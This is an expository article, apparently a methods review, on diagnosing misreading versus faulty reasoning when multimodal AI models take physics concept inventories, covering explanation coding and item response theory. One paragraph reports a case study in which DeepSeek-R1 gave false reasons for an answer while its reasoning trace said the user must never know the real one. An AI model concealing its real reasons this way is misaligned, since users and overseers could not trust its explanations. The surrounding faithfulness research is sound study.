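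It is also better to ask a model for every error that leads to an option than for one likely explanation. *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (2025) describes a method for writing distractors that fit a particular student, and one of its prompts asks a model to reconstruct the likely reasoning behind a student's wrong answer. For option C, a single reconstruction would sound convincing but leave out the other explanation. *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models reason about student misconceptions when they write distractors. A list of student misconceptions would not be enough for testing models, since it would contain few of the misreadings in the table.

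Changing the graph can make the example item more informative. Suppose the line runs from 2 m/s at 2 s to 8 m/s at 6 s, and the question asks for the acceleration at 5 s. The correct answer is still 1.5 m/s², and the height of the line at 5 s is still 6.5 m/s. But dividing the final velocity by the final time, the students' most common slope mistake, now gives 8/6, or about 1.3 m/s², while reading the starting velocity as zero gives 8/4, or 2.0 m/s². Including both numbers among the options makes it possible to distinguish the slope mistake from a misreading of the starting velocity.

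Some ambiguity remains. A model that subtracts the times but not the velocities also gets 2.0 m/s². For any misreading of a number as zero, a reasoning error that leaves out that number gives the same answer, so no choice of values can distinguish the two.

### Errors that the options do not cover

Even a carefully written set of distractors covers only the errors its author thought of. Rebello and Zollman (2004), in *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory*, gave 238 students four questions from the Force Concept Inventory, each in multiple-choice form to some students and in open form to others. For three of the questions, the share of correct answers was similar in both formats, but the wrong answers differed. On a question about an object's path, 28% of the open answers fell into a category that was missing from the multiple-choice options.

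A distractor can attract people who have not made the error it represents. In a second experiment with 234 students, Rebello and Zollman turned common answers to the open-ended version into new distractors. With the original options, over a fifth of students chose a path that curved backward. When the options also included a straight path going backward, only 5% chose the curve. It seems that many students had chosen the curve because it was the closest option to the straight path they had in mind. On another question, no student had drawn a certain curved path in the open-ended version, yet a sizable fraction chose it when it was among the options.

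Models may do the same. If a model misreads the start of the line in the original example item as 1 m/s, it will calculate an acceleration of 1.75 m/s², halfway between A and C. It may then choose C, which looks like a larger misreading, or A, which is correct. Two misreadings can also cancel out. A model that sees the whole line 2 m/s too low will read it as running from 0 to 6 m/s and get the correct slope. Polverini and Gregorcic found some responses in 2023 in which mistakes happened to produce a correct answer.

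Polverini and Gregorcic (2024) suggested testing chatbots on the TUG-K without the answer options, although most items would need rewriting. For an item with a numerical answer, it is easy to ask for the number first and show the options afterward. An answer of 1.75 m/s² would suggest that the model had misread one end of the line by 1 m/s, an error that none of the four options could have revealed.

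## Coding the model's written explanation

When a model chooses option C on the example item, its written explanation may show which of the two likely errors it made. Coding means reading each explanation and recording, by fixed rules, whether the model described the figure correctly and whether its reasoning was sound. Coding takes far more work than counting how often each option was chosen, and it covers only what the model wrote.

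### From two codes to three

Polverini and Gregorcic used two codes in 2023, one for vision and one for reasoning. In a 2024 follow-up, *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*, Polverini, Melin and colleagues found errors that fitted neither code. They gave ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment (BEMA), a 31-item inventory with many circuits, fields and graphs. They then coded all 420 of ChatGPT-4o's responses to the 14 items on which it scored below its average.

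Of these responses, 32% described the image wrongly and 14% gave a wrong physics law or rule. The most common difficulty was in applying a rule to the image. In 60% of the responses to 11 of the items, ChatGPT-4o described the image correctly and stated the right rule, but misapplied it. For instance, it gave the correct direction of a current and correctly stated the right-hand rule, which uses the hand to relate a current to its magnetic field, but gave the wrong direction for the field. Polverini and colleagues called this a difficulty with spatial coordination. Under the two-way definition it is a reasoning failure, although repeatedly confusing left with right is close to a vision problem.

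Tufino and colleagues adapted this scheme for their relativity test and kept the word "coordination", but gave it another meaning. They answer three yes/no questions about each response:

- Is the description of the figure correct?
- Is the physics correct, whether or not the description is?
- Does the chosen letter follow from what the model wrote?

When a model states a rule correctly but applies it wrongly, the BEMA study codes the mistake as a coordination error and the relativity study codes it as a physics error. The two studies' counts of coordination errors are therefore not comparable.

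Here is how the three questions would sort some possible responses to the example item:

| What the model writes | Description | Physics | Letter follows | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line from 2 to 8 m/s, (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5 | Right | Right | Yes | A |
| Line from 0 to 8 m/s, (8 − 0)/4 = 2.0 | Wrong | Right | Yes | C |
| Line from 2 to 8 m/s, 8/4 = 2.0 | Right | Wrong | Yes | C |
| Line from 2 to 8 m/s, (8 − 2)/4 = 1.5 | Right | Right | No | B |
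| Line from 0 to 6 m/s, (6 − 0)/4 = 1.5 | Wrong | Right | Yes | A |

The codes distinguish the two responses that end in C. They also identify the misreading in the last row, which a researcher who coded only wrong answers would miss.

This coding depends on the model writing down what it read. If it writes only that "the line reaches 8 m/s at 4 s, so the slope is 8/4", a coder can't tell whether the model saw where the line starts. Tufino and colleagues prompted for a description of the image, then a step-by-step derivation, then an answer letter. For graphs, it would be safer to ask for specific readings, such as both axis labels and the coordinates of both ends of the line.

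In the BEMA study, the letter that ChatGPT-4 gave did not match the content of its answer in 26.8% of responses, compared with 10.8% for ChatGPT-4o. In most of these cases, the models seemed to have misread the layout of the options, for example by pairing an arrow with the letter of the arrow next to it. Scoring the content instead of the letter raised ChatGPT-4's score from 50.2% to 60.7% and ChatGPT-4o's from 59.8% to 67.0%. ChatGPT-4's score rose from 0% to 100% on one item and fell by 40 percentage points on another, because there it had mostly given the correct letter by mistake.

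When the chosen letter does not follow from the explanation, the model may have misread the options rather than the graph. A table of chosen letters can therefore be wrong about what the model concluded. Typing out numerical options as a list removes most of this problem, but it remains when the options are graphs. On one BEMA item with six graphs as options, ChatGPT-4o always described correctly what the right graph should look like but failed to pick it out.

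### The relativity inventory

Tufino and colleagues used the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which has 21 items on relative motion, many with hand-drawn scenes. The test was still unpublished when they gave it to three models between December 2025 and January 2026. They ran each item 30 times on each model and coded all 1,890 responses, including the correct ones. For comparison, they used the answers of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento, who took the test after the relevant teaching.

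| Test-taker | Mean accuracy | Items right in every run | Items below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| Students | 62% | – | – |

Most of the wrong answers came with a faulty description of the figure. Gemini 3 Flash gave about 19 wrong answers in 630 runs, all with a faulty description and sound physics. Gemini 3 Pro gave 72, summed from the item-by-item results. All 72 had a faulty description, and eight also had faulty physics. GPT-5.2's errors were more mixed. About two thirds of its 168 wrong answers were on four items where faulty descriptions dominated, and the rest included physics errors and some answer letters that did not follow from the explanation.

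Tufino and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly because they misread the figures. That is a fair summary of this test, but the evidence comes from very few drawings. Thirteen of Flash's wrong answers were on one item, Q16, about the water surface in a container sliding down a rough slope. Three items account for 64 of Pro's 72 wrong answers. As Tufino and colleagues point out, the diagrams that caused trouble have a complicated spatial layout or use perspective. The error shares therefore can't be assumed to apply to flat line graphs like those in the TUG-K.

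The models' most common wrong answers were rarely the same as the students'. On the 11 items that GPT-5.2 sometimes got wrong, its most common distractor matched the students' on four, and it chose that distractor in at most 20% of runs on each. On the other seven items, it chose its most common distractor more often, and that distractor never matched the students'. Using what is known about students to interpret GPT-5.2's choices would therefore have given wrong interpretations on the items where the model failed most. The students worked in Italian and the models in English, which weakens the comparison, since a single word had made GPT-5.2 fail on Q1.

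### Three items that test distractor analysis

The model's explanations show that, on several items, a researcher would have guessed the wrong cause of the error from the chosen option alone.

Q4, printed in full in the preprint by Tufino and colleagues, is the clearest case. Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes by on a boat. At that moment, a drone takes off from point P and flies at constant speed to point Q on the opposite bank. The question is how the drone's speed in Alice's frame of reference compares with its speed in Roberto's. The options are greater (A), equal (B), impossible to determine without knowing the speeds (C), or less (D).

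About 84% of students correctly chose A, but GPT-5.2 chose C, "Impossible to determine", in all 30 runs. The coder found that all 30 responses applied sound physics to a misread drawing. The drone flies straight across the river, at right angles to the boat, but its path looks slanted in the perspective drawing, and GPT-5.2 treated the slant as real. A researcher listing errors in advance would probably have attributed C to faulty reasoning, because it looks like the answer of someone who doesn't know how to combine velocities.

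The formula for relative speed shows why that leads to C:

> v² = d² + b² − 2db cos θ

Here d is the drone's speed and b the boat's, both as Roberto sees them, θ is the angle between their directions, and v is the drone's speed as Alice sees it. At 90° the last term is zero, so v is always greater than d and the answer is A. If the drone's path slants toward the boat's direction at, say, 60°, the last term becomes −db, and v is greater than d only if the boat is faster than the drone. Without the speeds, it is impossible to say whether v is greater, so C is the correct answer to the question as GPT-5.2 misread it.

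Gemini 3 Pro answered A in 12 runs, C in 12 and D in six. The D answers came from the same misreading, but in four of those six runs the model also assumed that boats are generally slower than drones, which at 60° gives D. The coder recorded 14 of the model's 18 wrong answers as misreadings alone and the other four as misreadings combined with faulty physics.

Tufino and colleagues coded "diagonal" as a visual error whenever the model treated the slant of the line from P to Q as a physical fact. This rule fits the definition of a perception failure, since the model took wrong information from the figure. Some would call the error faulty reasoning instead, because the line is slanted on the page, and GPT-5.2 described it as it looks but failed to work out what the perspective drawing represents. Flat graphs avoid this dispute, but the result for Q4, 30 visual errors out of 30, depends on the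 rule.

On Q21, about orbital motion, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 17 of 30 runs and chose D in all 17. Its wrong answers were as concentrated as on Q4, but all 17 responses described the figure correctly and got the physics wrong. Students rarely chose D, so comparing the model's mistakes with students' mistakes would not have separated the two items either.

Q15 poses a different problem. It asks about the water surface in a container sliding down a frictionless slope, and the options are pictures. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the pictures in 23 of its 30 runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 25, but neither model ever answered incorrectly. Flash made more visual errors on this item than it gave wrong answers on the entire test. The models misdescribed one of the wrong options, so the mistake did not affect their answers.

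A count of all misdescriptions can therefore include errors that don't affect the answer. For each item, it helps to decide in advance which features of the figure the answer depends on, and to code errors about those features separately. In the example item, these features would be the axis labels and the ends of the line. An error about the gridlines would go in another column.

A model can also answer correctly when a second error cancels the first. In one response to Q16, GPT-5.2 argued that the water surface should be steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible, but it also misread the correct picture and so picked it.

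Q17 raises a smaller problem with the question of whether the chosen letter follows from the explanation. In Q17, a pendulum with a rigid rod is in free fall, and the bob moves in a circle. In 12 runs GPT-5.2 wrote that the bob would move in a straight line, then chose the parabola as "the closest description". The coder recorded faulty physics and a letter that did not follow. But a straight line was not among the options, so the mismatch did not mean that the model had contradicted itself. It did contradict itself once on Q6, about an apple seen from an accelerating train, where it argued for a straight line and then wrote that a projectile must follow a parabola.

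### What more reasoning effort changed

Tufino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 again with its reasoning set to medium and high effort. If misreading is a problem of perception, more thinking should not help much, whereas faulty physics should improve. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Item | Main fault with reasoning off | Off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 | Description | 0% | Near zero | Near zero |
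| Q15 | Description | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| Q17 | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Q20 | Description | 10% | 63% | 50% |
| Q21 | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |

Q4, Q17 and Q21 behave as expected, but Q15 does not. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong picture in 28 of 30 runs, and the coding attributes this mostly to misreading. Yet high reasoning effort corrected nearly all of these errors. The published article cites Q15 both as an example of failed spatial vision and as an item that improved because deeper reasoning removed faulty physics, two explanations that are hard to reconcile.

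This result has at least three possible explanations. With more effort, the model may have compared the pictures again and read them better, which would mean that effort can correct errors of perception. Or the model may have misdescribed the pictures harmlessly, as the two Gemini models did on the same item, and gone wrong for another reason. The third possibility is that the codes for Q15 are unreliable. Most of the models' initial descriptions of the containers were too vague to judge, so the coders based the visual code on how the model described its chosen picture later, in the physics section. That section also contains the model's reasoning, so the visual and reasoning codes for this item were not independent.

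Coding the descriptions from the high-effort runs would help to choose between these explanations, but the article gives only accuracy for them.

The rule that only reasoning failures respond to effort is therefore too strong. Q20 is another exception, with a gain of 53 percentage points at medium effort, while Q16 peaked at medium effort but stayed low. Accuracy that stays near zero at every effort level, as on Q4, is some evidence of misreading. Improvement is little evidence of the cause, because both kinds of item improved. Even these conclusions rest on a handful of items and one model. The temperature setting also changed along with effort, from 0.7 with reasoning off to OpenAI's unspecified default with reasoning on.

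The same difference in settings weakens the comparison between models. Both Gemini models ran with high reasoning effort, Google's default, while GPT-5.2 ran with none. Only GPT-5.2 made pure physics errors, but its accuracy on two of the items involved, Q17 and Q21, recovered almost fully once reasoning was on. Its more varied errors may come more from the setting than from the model. Temperature seems to matter less for the Gemini models, whose error patterns stayed the same in a repeat at 1.0, although the repeat used Gemini 3 Pro's successor.

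### When physics errors outnumber misreadings

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result from a manual count on a different set of questions. In *SEEPHYS*, they collected 2,000 open-ended physics questions, from middle school level to PhD qualifying exams. They then inspected 100 errors shared by three models and sorted each model's responses into nine categories.

| Model | Modeling flaws | Visual misinterpretation | Other |
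|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61 | 15 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 17 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48 | 11 | 41 |

A modeling flaw is a mistake in turning the problem into physics, such as using the wrong theorem or formula. Modeling flaws were three to four times as common as visual errors.

Much of the difference from the relativity study must come from the questions. The relativity inventory covers textbook ideas that the models mostly know, so misreading is the main remaining source of error. Many of the SeePhys questions are hard physics, and a quarter of the benchmark can be solved without the figure. Choosing only errors shared by all three models, including a very small one, may also have favored certain kinds of question. The TUG-K is closer to the relativity inventory in this respect because its physics is elementary.

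The totals also depend on the categories. Each SeePhys response has a single label, so one that misreads the figure and also uses the wrong formula counts under only one category. The definition of a modeling flaw includes drawing up the wrong circuit, which could just as well be a misreading. For example, o4-mini wrongly describes a bulb as short-circuited after a switch closes, and the label is visual misinterpretation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly describes two bulbs as connected in series after a switch closes, but the label is a modeling flaw. Another team could have labeled such borderline cases differently and reached quite different totals.

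Graphs are easier to label, as two SeePhys examples show. On a graph of electric potential against position, o4-mini clearly misread a 12 V rise as extending over 5 m instead of 2 m, and so got the slope wrong. In the other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a half-life from a decay curve as 0.51 s instead of 0.52 s. That also counts as visual misinterpretation, but it probably wouldn't have changed the model's choice on a multiple-choice item. A coder needs to fix a tolerance in advance, such as half a grid square, or the number of perception failures will depend on how strict the coder is.

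### How far coders agree

In the BEMA study, two people coded all 420 responses independently. They agreed on all three codes for 89% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

The published version of the relativity study reports a higher figure. Two of its authors independently coded 180 responses by GPT-5.2 and disagreed on only two, both times about the physics. A single coder then coded the remaining responses. Tufino and colleagues argue that the agreement is a conservative estimate because they mostly chose difficult items for this check.

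That seems too optimistic. The 180 responses are six sets of 30 runs, and the model often repeats itself, so two coders who agree on the first response in a set will probably agree on most of the others. This makes the check closer to six tests than to 180. It also left out Q4, Q17 and Q21, which the most interesting claims depend on. A better check would take two or three responses from every item and every model, and hide the final answer letter from whoever codes the description, since a coder who knows the answer is wrong may look harder for a misreading.

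Other evidence suggests that naming the type of an error is difficult even in favorable conditions. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 plant a single error of visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, or understanding of the question in each of thousands of explanations. Reviewers threw out every explanation whose error could plausibly belong to more than one type. On the 1,997 that remained, human experts named the type correctly between 76% and 90% of the time. The best of the 12 models tested, Gemini 3 Pro, was correct 67% of the time and GPT-5.2 64%, against 23% for random choice. These conditions don't hold for someone coding real explanations, which can contain several errors at once and can't be thrown out when they are ambiguous.

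Models can code written explanations, but they appear to label the steps more reliably than they check them against the image. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) asked models to split explanations into steps, label each step as perception or reasoning, and judge whether the perception steps matched the image. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, correlated with human coders at 0.93 on the type of step but at only 0.69 on whether the perception was correct. Checking perception requires the same visual skill that is being tested, and the judge may misread the same things as the model it is judging. For a graph item, the true readings are known, so the judge can compare the model's numbers with a list instead of reading the graph.

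### Whether the explanation shows what drove the answer

Even perfect coding would describe only the text of the explanation, as Tufino and colleagues acknowledge. Recent studies give reasons to doubt how much that text reveals about the cause of the model's answer.

A correct description of a graph is weaker evidence that the model read it than it appears, especially if the question reveals what such a graph usually looks like, because models often describe images they never received. When Asadi and colleagues asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about missing images in 20 subject areas, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Most did so 90–100% of the time when the prompt included instructions common in evaluations. The descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise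 holds that the output alone can't show whether a model relied on the image, and instead compares the model's responses with and without it.

Explanations also leave out influences on the answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera and added misleading cues, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. When a cue changed the answer, models trained with reinforcement learning to reason sometimes mentioned it, but less often when it was in the image than when it was in the text. The other models almost never mentioned it. Visual influences, which matter most for diagnosing misreading, are therefore the least likely to appear in a written explanation.

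Some of these explanations argued for the correct object and then abruptly named the other one. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest such breaks may be a warning sign of an influence the model has not mentioned. In the relativity study, a response like that would count as a letter that does not follow from the explanation. Such responses are rare but deserve a second look before anyone dismisses them as slips.

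A model may give a false account of its reasons. In a case study in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers made DeepSeek-R1, a text model, leave Einstein out of a list by inserting a thought into its reasoning. When asked why, the model gave respectable academic reasons, but it wrote in its reasoning trace that the user must never know the real one. This was a planted motive, far from an ordinary graph question, but it shows that the explanation a model presents can differ from its actual reasoning.

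That gap affects the relativity study. The Gemini models reasoned before writing their answers, so they may have chosen an option before describing the figure, then fitted the description to it. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 had to write its description first. This order makes it more plausible that the description shaped the answer, but does not prove it. Asking for a description can therefore change the result, either by preserving an early mistake or by making the model examine the figure more carefully. Tufino and colleagues did not try other prompts.

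Some evidence supports using the written explanation. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied two models that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced the close-ups with irrelevant parts of the image, but it changed much more when they put mistakes into the written reasoning. The written steps therefore affected the models' answers, while the close-ups often did not. However, the models still had the full original image, so they may not have needed the close-ups.

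For Q4, evidence beyond the explanation also supports the diagnosis of misreading. The misreading leads to the option GPT-5.2 chose, more effort did not help, and Gemini 3 Pro, a model from another company, misread the drawing in the same way. Q15 has no such support. The written descriptions suggest misreading, but the response to effort suggests otherwise. Giving GPT-5.2 a correct written description of the containers might resolve this conflict, whereas rereading the same 30 explanations would not.

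## Fitting a model with one ability

The usual input to item response theory is a table with one row per test-taker, one column per item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. From this, a researcher estimates how strong each test-taker is and how hard each item is. The table leaves out the chosen distractor and the explanation a coder would read, so it can't show what caused a particular error, though it can sometimes show that the errors as a whole have more than one source.

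Each multimodal model should have only one row, with its most frequent result on each item, because repeated runs don't count as separate test-takers.

### From ability to a chance of success

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model. It gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

> P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(θ − b)])

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp[x] means eˣ. P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one unit higher.

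The two-parameter model also gives each item a discrimination, a:

> P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The higher the discrimination, the more steeply P rises around the item's difficulty, and the better the item separates test-takers who are close in ability. The three-parameter model adds c, the chance that even a very weak test-taker gets the item right:

> P = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Suppose a test-taker of ability 1 answers an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.5. In the two-parameter model, a(θ − b) is 0.75, so P, the probability of a correct answer, is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.472), or 68%. The Rasch model, which sets every discrimination to 1, gives 62%. The three-parameter model gives 76% if c is 0.25, the chance of guessing right among four options.

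Ability has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set the group's average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1 among 15 multimodal models therefore doesn't mean the same as an ability of 1 among students.

Software then searches for the abilities and item parameters that make the observed table most probable. This works well with thousands of students but less well with a few dozen models. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, fitted the two-parameter model to 24 language models, so they had only 24 right-or-wrong results from which to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. They kept the estimates stable by assuming in advance that extreme values were unlikely, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully compensate for having so few models.

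Using item parameters estimated from students is not a safe solution to the problem. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) found that the answers of 18 language models mostly correlated only weakly with the predictions of IRT models fitted to students' answers.

### How much one answer says about ability

Fisher information measures how much an answer to an item helps to pin down a test-taker's ability. In the two-parameter model it is:

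> I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

For a test-taker of ability 1, the information from the item above is 1.5² × 0.68 × 0.32, or 0.49. It peaks at 0.56 for an ability of 0.5, where the result is hardest to predict. For a test-taker of ability 3, who would get the item right 98% of the time, it is 0.05. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A test of 26 such items would give a test-taker of ability 1 a standard error of about 0.28.

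*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies the same measure to language models, and the most informative items are again those whose difficulty is close to the model's ability. This is a problem for the TUG-K, because GPT-5 answered 15 of its items correctly in all 60 runs, and those items provide very little information about its ability.

Fisher information measures how much an item helps to estimate a model's ability. If a model can fail an item through either misreading or bad reasoning, the item may have high Fisher information and still be useless for identifying which one caused an error.

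### One ability on the Force Concept Inventory

Physics education researchers have fitted all three IRT models to the Force Concept Inventory. Wang and Bao (2010), in *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory*, used the three-parameter model on the answers of 2,802 students at Ohio State University, who took the 30-item test in the second week of an introductory mechanics course. The students averaged 15.8 correct answers. Here are four of the items:

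| Item | Students correct | Discrimination | Difficulty | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 1.19 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 13 | 38% | 2.83 | 0.58 | 11% |
| 16 | 70% | 0.87 | −0.17 | 34% |
| 29 | 57% | 0.32 | −0.15 | 11% |

Wang and Bao's formula multiplies each discrimination by 1.7, so their values need multiplying by 1.7 before anyone uses them in the formulas above.

Students answer items 4 and 13 correctly at similar rates, but item 13 separates strong students from weak ones more sharply. On item 4, the predicted chance of success rises from 29% for an average student to 66% for one a standard deviation better. On item 13, it rises from 16% to 90%. Item 29 hardly separates strong students from weak ones.

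On 21 of the 30 items, the guessing parameter is below 20%, the rate for random guessing among five options, probably because weak students choose distractors that match their misconceptions instead of guessing at random. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) mentions doubts about using a guessing parameter for tests of this kind and uses the two-parameter model instead. The doubts apply to multimodal models too. GPT-5.2 never got Q4 of the relativity inventory right in 30 runs because it misread the drawing the same way each time.

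Estimating ability with IRT added little to counting correct answers. Wang and Bao found that estimated ability rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of correct answers (R² = 0.994), and each additional correct answer raised it by about 0.15 units. IRT was mostly useful to them for learning about the items.

They also analyzed the correlations between items to check whether one ability was enough. The largest component was about five times the size of the next. They judged a single ability to be a reasonable assumption, though they said a clear-cut case would show a much larger gap.

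### Same record, same ability

A single ability cannot separate misreading from faulty reasoning, and for the two-parameter model it is easy to show why. Let xᵢ be 1 if the test-taker got item i right and 0 if not. If we already know the item parameters, the logarithm of the probability of the whole record is:

> ℓ(θ) = θ Σ aᵢxᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢxᵢ − Σ log(1 + exp[aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)])

The estimated ability is the θ that makes this expression largest. Because the second term doesn't contain θ and the third doesn't contain the answers, the answers affect the estimate only through Σ aᵢxᵢ, the number of correct answers, each weighted by its item's discrimination. *Relating the Ramsay Quotient Model to the Classical D-Scoring Rule* (Robitzsch, 2023) describes this as a well-known property of the model. In the Rasch model, the unweighted number of correct answers is all that's needed from the answers to estimate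 ability.

Two multimodal models with the same record of right and wrong answers therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one misread the graph in every question it got wrong and the other read those graphs correctly but reasoned badly.

Different records can also give the same estimated ability. Suppose a test has three items, all of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The first item tests graph reading and the other two test reasoning. One model gets only the graph-reading item right, and another gets only the two reasoning items right. Both have a weighted sum of 1.5 and an estimated ability of 0, although the first model is better at reading graphs and the second is better at reasoning.

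The three-parameter model has no such fixed weighted sum, but its ability estimate still depends only on which answers were right, so models with identical records again get identical estimates. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) identify the same problem with correct answers, since ordinary IRT can't determine whether a model succeeded by combining the image with the text or in some other way. They therefore give each model several abilities.

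Even with one ability, IRT can flag surprising errors. A test-taker of ability 1 should get an item with difficulty −1 and discrimination 1.5 right 95% of the time, so a wrong answer is worth checking. But on a test of 26 such items, we would expect about one wrong answer by chance, and this method doesn't explain what caused an error.

### Items that stay correlated

One sign of a second ability is that some items remain correlated after the researcher fits a model with one ability. Yen's Q₃ measures this as the correlation between two items' residuals across all test-takers. A residual is the actual result (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus the predicted probability of a correct answer. In the example with a 68% chance of success, a correct answer leaves a residual of 0.32 and a wrong answer leaves −0.68. A common rule of thumb flags Q₃ values above 0.2.

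Suppose two items have graphs whose horizontal axis starts at 2 s instead of zero. Models that overlook this, even otherwise strong ones, will tend to get both items wrong. The residuals of the two items will then be positively correlated, which violates local independence. For this to happen, it is enough that both items depend on something other than the main ability. As Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out, the model doesn't have to remember one item while answering the next.

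In *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), Stewart, Zabriskie and colleagues found such leftover correlations in 4,716 tests that students took after instruction. They removed the effect of the total score, a simpler adjustment than Q₃. Items 21 to 24, which share one description of a situation, stayed correlated. They explain that a student who misinterprets a shared description may get every item in the block wrong. But items 4, 15 and 28, which all require only Newton's third law, also stayed correlated.

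The first group could therefore reflect misreading, while the second more likely reflects reasoning. The correlations alone don't distinguish the two explanations, so a researcher has to look at what the items have in common.

*Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory* (2024) applied Q₃ to a different set of answers and reports that local independence held overall. A test can pass an overall check even if a few pairs of items are still correlated. Those pairs have little effect on ability estimates, but they are the most interesting part of the data for diagnosis.

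That is also a reason to be careful with the Rasch tradition's approach to items that don't fit. Meyer, Griston and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*, follow the view that when items don't fit, one should revise the test, not the statistical model. This makes sense for building a good measuring instrument, but removing an item that fits badly because its graph is unusually hard to read would also remove evidence of misreading.

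For multimodal models, the main obstacle is again the small number of test-takers. With 15 models, nearly half of all item pairs would have a correlation stronger than 0.2, positive or negative, by chance. Reducing that share to 5% would take about 100 unrelated models, and even then about 15 of the 325 pairs on a 26-item test would still correlate that strongly by chance.

The absence of leftover correlations is also weak evidence that the items measure only one ability. If every item requires reading and reasoning in about the same proportions, the single ability will combine both, and the one-ability model will appear to fit.

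### Coding what makes an item hard

A researcher can also look for a second ability by testing whether visual and reasoning demands each make items harder. The linear logistic test model (LLTM) does this by splitting the difficulty in the Rasch model into parts:

> bᵢ = Σ qᵢₖηₖ + d

Here qᵢₖ is 1 if item i makes demand k and 0 otherwise, ηₖ (eta) is how much that demand adds to the difficulty, and d is a constant that fixes the zero point. The researcher sets each qᵢₖ by inspecting the items, and the software estimates each ηₖ from the answers. If two items differ in only one demand, the difference in their difficulties is the η of that demand.

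On Beichner's slope items, 73% of students answered correctly when the line passed through the origin, compared with 21% and 25% for the two lines that did not. If we ignore differences in ability between students, this drop is roughly 2.2 units of difficulty. For students, the extra difficulty comes mostly from reasoning. For a multimodal model, it could come from reading the line's non-zero start or from subtracting it, the two demands behind option C of the example item.

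Coding reading and subtraction as two demands helps only if they don't always occur together. The test would need several items of each of these kinds:

| Item | Read a non-zero start | Find a slope | Subtract the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the starting velocity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for the slope of a line through the origin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks for a slope, with the starting velocity stated in the text | 0 | 1 | 1 |
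| Asks for a slope, with the starting velocity shown only in the graph | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The TUG-K has no items like those in the first row.

It is also hard to tell whether a set of codes is good. In *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017) explain that the usual statistical test nearly always rejects the LLTM in favor of the Rasch model, because a few demands rarely account for every difference in difficulty. Researchers therefore tend to report the correlation between the difficulties rebuilt from the codes and those from the Rasch model. *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task* reports a correlation of 0.94 even though the test rejected the LLTM. However, the LLTM had only five fewer parameters than the Rasch model, which makes a close match easier to achieve.

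Baghaei and Hohensinn replaced the experts' codes with random ones on two language tests and still got average correlations of 0.50 to 0.55. The experts' codes produced a correlation of 0.85 on the listening test, higher than at least 95% of the random sets, but their correlation of 0.72 on the reading test did not meet that threshold.

Random codes do this well because the tests are short. On average, k randomly coded demands account for about k/(n − 1) of the variance in difficulty among n items. Six such demands on a 26-item test would therefore give a correlation of about 0.49, so anyone who codes the TUG-K should also compare their codes with random ones.

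Even a well-supported LLTM describes items and can't identify the cause of a single error. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from a visual demand and 0.6 from a reasoning demand. These numbers show how much harder each demand makes the item for the whole group, and the formula applies them equally to every test-taker. They don't imply that 60% of the wrong answers are misreadings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that the LLTM allows several demands per item but only one ability per test-taker. Any model of ability 1 therefore has a predicted 38% chance of success on this item, whether its weakness is reading graphs or reasoning about them.

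## Modelling which option is chosen

An ordinary IRT table records options B, C and D of the example item as the same answer. Two kinds of statistical model distinguish them. The nominal response model (NRM), which R. Darrell Bock published in 1972, predicts how likely a test-taker of a given ability is to choose each option. The multiple-choice DINA model replaces ability with a list of skills and links each option to the skills of the people who tend to choose it. The DINA model is better suited to diagnosis, but option C is a problem for both.

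### The nominal response model

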